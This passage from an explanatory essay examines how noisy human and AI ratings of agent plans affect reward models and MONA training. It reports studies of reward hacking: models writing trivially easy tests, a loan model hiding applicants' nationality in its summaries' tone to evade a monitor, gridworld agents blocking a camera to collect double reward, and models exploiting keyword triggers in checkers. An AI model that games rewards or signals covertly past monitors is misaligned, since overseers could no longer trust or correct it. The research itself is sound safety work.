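The researchers who carried out the ideas changed only details of the experiments, such as datasets and sample sizes. They made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea. Reviewers found the finished projects about equally faithful to the original proposals (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas).

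One kind of change affected only AI ideas. Six of them called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding those six ideas makes the drop in AI scores slightly larger, for example 1.92 points on effectiveness. The need for this change was also partly a failure of the plans. They were supposed to be feasible within three months, and an accurate feasibility rating should have taken the cost of the evaluators into account.

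The second round also had a different panel of reviewers. If they were stricter overall, scores for human ideas should have fallen as much as scores for AI ideas, but three of the four scores for human ideas hardly changed.

Regression to the mean is another possible explanation, because a group that scores well partly by luck will usually score lower the next time. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random instead of selecting the top scorers, which removes the most common cause of this effect, but the 24 AI ideas could still have happened to get generous reviewers. If their whole 1.17-point lead on effectiveness had been luck, it should have shrunk to about zero, but it became a deficit of 0.66. Chance in the second round could have produced that deficit, but the test comparing the two groups' losses accounts for noise in both rounds and gives a p-value of 0.003 for effectiveness.

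A more convincing explanation is that many first-round reviewers assumed the method would work and judged how good the paper would be, instead of forecasting the results. One reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and wrote that the work would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded. Once there were results, nearly every reviewer took them into account, and many noticed weak comparisons or heavy computing requirements that first-round reviewers had rarely mentioned.

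This affected both kinds of idea, so it explains the larger drop for AI ideas only if the AI proposals benefited more from the assumption. That seems likely, since they described ambitious experiments in confident detail. One proposal included part of a dataset that doesn't exist, and the researcher had to remove it. This suggests asking people who rate plans for the probability that a plan will work, separately from how good the result would be if it did.

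The second-round scores aren't a pure measure of success either. The AI ideas lost a point on novelty, even though disappointing results can't make an idea less original. Changes in the novelty score also correlated at 0.81 with changes in the overall score, which looks like a halo effect. The effectiveness score should be least affected because its definition refers directly to the results.

All the ideas were about how to prompt language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current agents. The study also excluded one idea that was too vague to carry out, which was perhaps the clearest failure.

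The study also didn't retest feasibility, the score closest to a plausibility rating. *HARPA* (2025) provides some evidence that feasibility ratings predict success. Experts rated proposals from its AI system as more feasible than those from a rival system, and an automated research agent carried them out successfully nearly twice as often. But this comparison between systems doesn't show that experts could pick the better of two proposals from the same system. Whether an experiment can be made to run is also probably easier to predict than whether a new method will beat the existing ones.

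### Everyday plans that people trusted

The task in the study by He and colleagues is closer to approving a plan, because people judged plans that an AI agent would carry out. The 248 participants were in four groups, based on whether they could edit the agent's plans and whether they could correct the agent as it worked. The 63 people in one group could do neither, so their forecasts can be compared directly with what the agent did.

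| Task | Expert score for the plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book the Amsterdam flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a week in Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |

On average, 87% of people trusted a plan, but only 54% of runs succeeded. Trust was almost as high for the currency plan, which never worked, as for the alarm plan, which nearly always did.

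The currency plan failed because one step combined two transactions and this agent turned each main step into a single action. A tutorial had explained that rule to participants. A human assistant could have followed the plan without trouble, so participants had to consider how this agent would carry it out to spot the flaw.

The television plan ended with a step to notify the user, but the agent had no tool for doing that. In the example run that He and colleagues published, the agent submitted the repair request twice. The experts found no flaw in the Japan plan, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Someone who trusted that plan may have judged it correctly and still been wrong about how it would turn out.

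He and colleagues counted trust as well placed if a person trusted a plan with an expert score of 5 or distrusted one with a lower score. Trust was well placed about half the time in every group.

| What people could do | Average plan quality | Trust matched the expert score | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither edit the plan nor correct the agent | 3.8 | 51% | 54% |
| Correct the agent as it worked | 3.8 | 50% | 53% |
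| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 50% | 47% |
| Do both | 3.7 | 50% | 56% |

This measure is too strict in some cases. Trusting the credit card plan counts as a mistake because the experts gave that plan a 3, even though it worked 78% of the time.

People who could edit a plan had a reason to study it closely, but they didn't judge plans any better. Editing improved the currency plan from an average of 2.0 to about 2.4, and the share of correct results rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it damaged plans that were already good. The alarm plan gave correct results in 89% to 95% of runs without editing, but only 75% to 82% when people could change it. Those who could edit were also less confident about the plans.

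The experts' ratings did help predict which plans would work, though. Across all four groups, the agent succeeded in 1.8% of runs when the experts gave the final plan a 1 or 2, 59% when they gave it a 3 or 4, and 66.7% when they gave it a 5. The experts were the researchers themselves, who knew the agent's rules and had a list of the correct actions. Ordinary raters might do better with the same information. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, and current agents would probably avoid some of these mistakes, but that wouldn't make people better at noticing the ones that remain.

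### Should raters see what happened?

Seeing the result helped people notice failures. In the group that could neither edit nor correct, 11% distrusted the currency plan before the agent carried it out, and 48% distrusted the result afterward. About half still trusted the run, even though it had left out one of the two transactions.

Liang and colleagues found a larger effect in shopping advice, though that is a chat task rather than a plan. They used simulated customers to train two chatbots, one on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulated purchase. They also recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. The participants rated their chatbot twice, once before and once after those who bought a product found out whether it met their needs.

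| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one of them left its customers worse off on average than buying nothing would have. Their first ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with true value, which is −1 for a product that fails to meet the customer's need, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

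Waiting for real outcomes can be slow, expensive or harmful, so Liang and colleagues suggest simulating them. A rater who predicts the outcome relies on beliefs that the chatbot can influence. A separate AI model can instead simulate the purchase from the product's real features, without reading the conversation. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't influence them and so gains nothing by lying.

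Farquhar and colleagues object that an agent may be able to influence the outcomes. They prove that an agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the current step. Simulating the outcomes doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because in one of their experiments an agent learned to exploit approval based on simulated outcomes.

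The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the simulated purchase doesn't depend on the chatbot's description of the product. But simulating a plan requires reading what the agent wrote. If the booking agent's last step is "confirm that the user has arrived on time", a poor simulator may report that the user arrived on time. So the case for simulated hindsight looks weaker for plans than for shopping advice, unless the simulator works out the consequences of each action without relying on the outcomes stated in the plan.

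Farquhar and colleagues would rather put more effort into judging steps in advance. Raters don't have to decide on the spot during training, so approval could come from a prediction market or even a research project on whether a step is wise. Nobody has shown how much this would improve ratings of plans.

Developers can also learn from outcomes that the agent could not have influenced. Wen and colleagues trained an AI model on the published results of other people's methods. They then had it compare ideas from a set of 35 unpublished ones that researchers had carried out, including some written by AI. It correctly judged which idea worked better 63.6% of the time.

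Human raters could practise in a similar way, by predicting how old plans turned out and then seeing the results. This appears compatible with MONA, which only rules out approval based on the consequences of the agent's own actions. The old plans would have to resemble the new ones. Someone would also have to check that the plans counted as successes had really worked, or the raters would learn to approve plans that only appeared to work.

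## What happens to a model trained on unreliable ratings?

Suppose the booking agent writes 16 plans for the Amsterdam trip, Marta scores all of them, and the developer keeps the plan with the highest score. That plan is probably better than average, but not by as much as its score suggests, because the highest-scoring plans tend to be ones that Marta rated too highly.

If true quality and errors both follow normal distributions, the top plan's real advantage over the average plan is

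expected true gain = reliability × observed lead

The observed lead is the gap between the top score and the average score. With the variances invented earlier, Marta's scores have a standard deviation of 0.95. The highest of 16 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top plan leads by 1.68 points. Her reliability is 0.33, so the true gain is 0.56 points. A perfect judge would gain 0.97. ("True" here means a higher universe score, which may or may not mean that the plan works.)

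Errors supply the rest of the lead, each in proportion to its variance.

| Best of 16 plans (invented variances) | Observed lead | From true quality | From luck with the wording | From raters' tastes and slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater, 1 wording | 1.68 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 5 raters, 1 wording | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited raters, 1 wording | 1.12 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 10 raters, each with a different wording | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
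| Perfect judge | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |

Adding raters raises the true gain, but it also raises the gain from luck with the wording, from 0.19 to 0.28. When individual raters' mistakes no longer affect which plan wins, both the quality of the plans and any quirks of the form have more influence.

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, and each new batch of plans resembles the ones selected before. If Marta skims the last line of one plan, her mistake helps only that plan, but if her form favors numbered lists, the agent will write more of them.

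Normally distributed rating errors make selection less effective but never harmful. Choosing among 1,000 plans instead of 16 would still raise Marta's true gain from 0.56 to about 1.0. Rare plans with very large rating errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 200 falsely states that the user has confirmed the date, and every rater gives such plans top marks. The developer would pick one of these plans about 8% of the time when choosing among 16, and 99% of the time when choosing among 1,000.

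### What a reward model averages out, and what it learns

A reward model can be more accurate than the ratings that trained it, because it learns patterns across many plans. Suppose confirming the date makes a plan 0.3 points better on average. Two ratings would hardly show this, since single ratings have a standard deviation of about 1. But with 500 plans that confirm the date and 500 that don't, each rated once by a different person, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so the effect is clearly detectable.

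The same averaging also preserves consistent errors. If the form makes numbered lists look 0.3 points better than they are, the reward model will learn this error as surely as it learns the value of confirming the date. If Owen supplied all the ratings, it would also learn his personal tastes.

Averaging also requires repeated examples of the same kind of flaw. Owen marked the flight plan down because its dates clashed with the meeting. If only a handful of plans in the dataset have a clash like that, the reward model has few ratings from which to learn that such clashes matter.

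Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging doesn't remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if each rater's errors are independent of everyone else's. For example, raters who work alone might all favour shorter plans when they are tired. Correlation between raters is a further problem, because a hundred correlated ratings contain less information than a hundred independent ones.

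Real human data provides some evidence of both effects, though it concerns chat responses. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model whose training data included 160,800 human comparisons. In 26% of those pairs, the model gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected.

In some of those mismatches, the reward model may have been right and the human label wrong. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched that choice both before and after training on these comparisons, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had never matched it. This gap could also arise because the two AI models share preferences that people don't have.

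The reward model had also learned preferences that nobody intended. With the other measured features held equal, it scored a harmless response 2.09 points higher than a harmful one, and an eloquent response 0.81 points higher than a plain one. The preference for eloquence predated the human comparisons. It was 1.40 points before the model trained on them, and training on 160,800 comparisons did not remove it.

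### How much random noise can training absorb?

Several recent experiments add known amounts of noise to training data. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026) trained reward models on pairs of chat responses graded on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. They replaced some of the grades with random ones and tested the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

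| Random labels | RewardBench average | Difficult chat comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.728 | 0.897 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.678 | 0.885 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.636 | 0.878 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.548 | 0.743 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.441 | 0.480 |

The average score fell by less than nine points when half the labels were random. As the share of random labels grew, accuracy fell earlier on difficult comparisons than on safety comparisons. This may matter for approval because an agent's plans become closer in quality as it improves. The individual scores are rough, though, since accuracy on reasoning rose from 0.619 to 0.724 when the share of random labels increased from 50% to 75%.

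Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic noise, which moved each affected label up or down one grade with equal probability. Moving every label this way left the average at 0.846. The result shows that one-grade errors do little harm when they cancel out, but it doesn't show what would happen if all the raters erred in the same direction.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how many responses a developer can select from before adding more stops helping. A 70-billion-parameter AI model stood in for the human judge and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons of chat responses. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on these comparisons, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 new responses, and checked the picks against the large model's own scores.

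They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far selection moves the agent from its original behaviour. Picking the best of 16 responses gives a K of about 1.8, and the best of 8,192 gives about 8.0. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit, so optimizing harder than the data can support brings no further gain and may do harm. Progress is also slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only 40%.

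Aouad and colleagues then added random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels. The gain still followed the same curve, though slightly less closely (R² fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smallest reward model). They also analyze a simple case in which someone compares every response in a set with every other. They prove that, despite random errors, the response with the most wins has, on average, almost the highest true reward once the set is large. The proof assumes that the errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a mistake that the judge makes every time.

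For pass-or-fail rewards, one number summarizes how much random errors weaken training:

J = 1 − (share of bad outputs approved) − (share of good outputs rejected)

If raters approve 30% of bad plans and reject 20% of good ones, J (1 minus the two error rates) is 0.5, and the difference in average reward between good and bad plans is half what it would be without errors. If J is zero, good and bad plans receive the same average reward, and if it is negative, bad plans receive more, so training favours them.

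*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses this measure in a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, such as programs that mark mathematics answers. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. Their model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the reward was reversed on only 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4.

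Lenient errors may do more harm than harsh ones. In a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues with J held at 0.3, the model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when the errors were mostly rejections of good programs, and 14.6 when they were mostly approvals of bad ones. The gap between the last two scores is small, but it suggests that a developer who uses a pass mark should worry more about lenient raters than harsh ones.

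These experiments all used simulated noise, and human errors can follow a different pattern. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Most simulations instead spread errors evenly.

Human labels can also be worse than random. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's choices with the simulator's reward in two datasets about a simulated robotic hand that manipulates a pen. The choices contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, while random choices would contradict it about 50% of the time. The paper calls this noise, but unless the datasets were very small, people must have shared a mistake or judged something that the reward leaves out. Collecting more labels of the same kind would make a reward model more confident in the wrong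 ranking, or at least in one that differs from the simulator's.

### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of error matters more than how common it is. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that depend on something the model controls, such as a keyword, can ruin training even if they are rare at the start.

Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, showed this with arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the model ended up answering only 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model used the word before training and how much extra reward the word brought.

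A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it added too little reward for the model to exploit it. By the same reasoning, a false claim that fools half the raters should be less dangerous than one that fools everybody. So a few raters like Owen could protect a model even when the majority outvotes them, as long as their low scores affect the reward. This is an extrapolation from arithmetic, and an agent might still learn which claims fool the most people.

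AI judges have similar weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues used an AI judge to train a model. The judge tended to approve responses with a generic opening, and 94% of the model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". A person would notice that at once, but would be more likely to miss that a plan is slightly too confident or tidy.

The closest parallel to luck with the wording comes from another experiment in the survey, in which researchers trained a model against an AI judge of reasoning steps. When they rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, because that part came from wording that raised the judge's scores and not from better reasoning. No comparable test exists for human approval of plans, but researchers could easily run one by having someone rewrite an agent's plans from before and after training in the same plain style, then measuring how much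 of the improvement in ratings remains.

Rating errors can also become more common as an agent improves. One checker that works without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Raters who reliably spot an untrained agent's bad plans may similarly start to miss them as the agent improves, because a stronger agent's bad plans look more like good ones.

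### What MONA optimizes

MONA, the training method that relies on advance approval, ignores the rewards that later steps will bring. In each situation s, the agent should choose the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward from the task and r_A is the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore selects on approval at every step, much as the developer did with Marta's scores for 16 plans.

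Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the overseer's approval equals the true value of continuing in the best possible way. If the approval equals the true value of letting a particular expert continue, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Both results assume that the overseer's estimates contain no errors.

Researchers tested MONA in three small environments designed to encourage an agent to cheat over several steps. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards but could look further ahead.

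In a programming task, a language model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid, correct tests, even if they were not thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, so its code earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code.

In a loan task, the model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their finances 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality covertly through the summary's tone, for instance by describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained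 with MONA performed about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid where an agent is supposed to push only one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and collect two rewards. Ordinary training produced agents that blocked the camera, while MONA produced agents that pushed in one box. In one test, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating.

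### Noisy approval in a gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox again for the only test of how much noise the approval can contain. They calculated the correct value of each situation for an agent that behaves as intended, added normally distributed noise, and used the result as approval. They also varied the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent optimizes, which is one in pure MONA.

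When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, because it had to rely more on the task's own rewards. Longer horizons also make cheating more likely. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating. But noise seems to raise the minimum useful horizon, which narrows the range of horizons that are both safe and effective. A developer who can't recognize cheating would have trouble finding that range.

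Very noisy approval can be worse than none. At a noise level of 0.9, almost as large as the reward of 1 for a box, MONA was worse at preventing cheating than it was without approval.

All of the noise in the gridworld experiment was simulated, with no human raters and no agent writing persuasive text. It averaged zero and favoured no particular kind of move, whereas human raters can favour long plans, confident explanations or whatever the rating form displays most prominently. The result is encouraging about random errors, but it provides little evidence about errors that raters share.

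### Approval based on outcomes, and learned approval

Replacing the overseer's forecast with results to improve noisy approval can bring back exploitation, even when the model still optimizes only one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval. The model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy's decisions followed that tone.

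Delegating the forecast carries a similar risk. An overseer might open a prediction market on whether a step will turn out well, and traders who noticed the hidden nationality could correctly predict a high reward without mentioning why. The overseer would then be rewarding a trick that only the traders had seen. If the reward is faulty, forecasting it more accurately does not always improve the overseer's approval.

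*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* tested approval from a trained model, which is closer to how developers would use human ratings. One classifier estimated the probability that a move was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two. The classifiers learned from simulated runs, not from people.

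| Rate in Camera Dropbox | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it rarely did the task. Its best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. The paper suggests that the agents may not have trained for long enough to learn anything, including how to cheat. Longer training could produce an agent that does the task well or one that cheats, so the zero in the table isn't evidence that learned approval is safe.

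### Which remedy fits which error?

Each of the usual remedies helps with some errors and does nothing about others.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More raters | Slips and differences in taste | Mistakes that everyone makes |
| Varied wordings | Luck with one wording | Mistakes that people make under every wording |
| Scores adjusted for the rater | Severity and uneven use of the scale | Taste and shared mistakes |
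| Predicting the spread of ratings, not only the mean | Overconfidence about disputed plans | Mistakes on which raters agree |
| Weaker optimization | Harm from extreme errors of any kind | Ordinary errors, and some true gain is lost |

When the ratings will train a reward model, extra raters are often more useful on new plans than on plans already rated. With the invented variances and a budget of 5,000 ratings, rating 5,000 plans once each would estimate the value of confirming the date with a standard error about 38% smaller than rating 1,000 plans five times each, because the peculiarities of individual plans would average out over more plans. Some plans still need several ratings to show how much the raters disagree. Extra AI raters add less information than the same number of independent raters would. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading AI judges together provided only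 about as much information as two independent votes.

The developer could also have some raters judge the plan without the agent's explanation. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain an action before the overseer rates it can make it easier for the agent to win approval for a bad one. For a bias the developer already knows about, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) proposes adding training pairs in which the version with the overrated feature is marked as worse. For example, a reward model that overrates numbered lists could be trained on pairs that show the same plan with and without numbering, with the unnumbered version preferred. This could overcorrect, since numbering sometimes makes a plan clearer.

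Perfect adjustment for severity would raise the true gain from choosing the top-rated of 16 plans only from 0.52 to 0.56 in the invented example, with a different rater for each plan. The reviewers of research proposals varied much more in severity, and the same adjustment would increase the true gain from choosing by their feasibility scores by about 20%. Corrections also need updating as raters drift, and anchor plans are used for this.

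A related proposal, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), gives more weight to comparisons that reliable raters agree on. This makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness. But it would give little weight to a comparison where only Owen noticed the date, and full weight to one where every rater missed it.

Predicting the spread of ratings can preserve Owen's warning. The five scores for the flight plan, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2, have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Another plan with scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3 has a lower mean, 3.8, but a standard deviation of 0.4. If the reward is the mean minus half the standard deviation, the flight plan gets 3.45 and the other plan gets 3.6, so the agent learns to prefer the plan that nobody strongly objects to.

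*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that similarly reduces the reward when annotators disagree or when several estimates of an action's value differ. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on simple grids and simulated robots, with simulated annotators. It assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is greatest. But the three raters who forgot the time difference between London and Amsterdam gave identical scores, so the penalty for disagreement would have been zero. Penalizing disagreement could also make an agent bland, because raters disagree about taste and values as well as about mistakes.

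Afsharrad and colleagues developed a graded reward model, which predicts a probability for each grade of preference instead of a simple win or loss. It misranked 282 RewardBench pairs, while an ordinary model trained on the same data misranked 433. But it derives all the probabilities from a single gap between the two responses' scores, so it can't distinguish two firmly opposed groups of raters from one undecided group.

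Weaker optimization is the only remedy in the table that doesn't depend on knowing what kind of error the ratings contain. One version, called quantilization, picks at random from the best-scoring plans instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose again that one plan in 200 contains a false claim that earns top marks from everyone. Picking at random from the top tenth of plans will select one of these 5% of the time, compared with 99% for taking the best of 1,000. But it also gives up nearly half the gain that the best of 1,000 would offer if there were no such plans.

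More commonly, developers penalize the agent for moving too far from its original behaviour, or stop training early. Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance isn't directly connected to danger, since a small change can be harmful and a large one harmless. It's also hard to choose how strong the penalty should be if the overseer can't recognize reward hacking. The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives some guidance, because it ties the amount of optimization to the number of comparisons, but it assumes that errors are independent. If all the raters believe the same false claim, collecting more comparisons doesn't make it safer to optimize harder.
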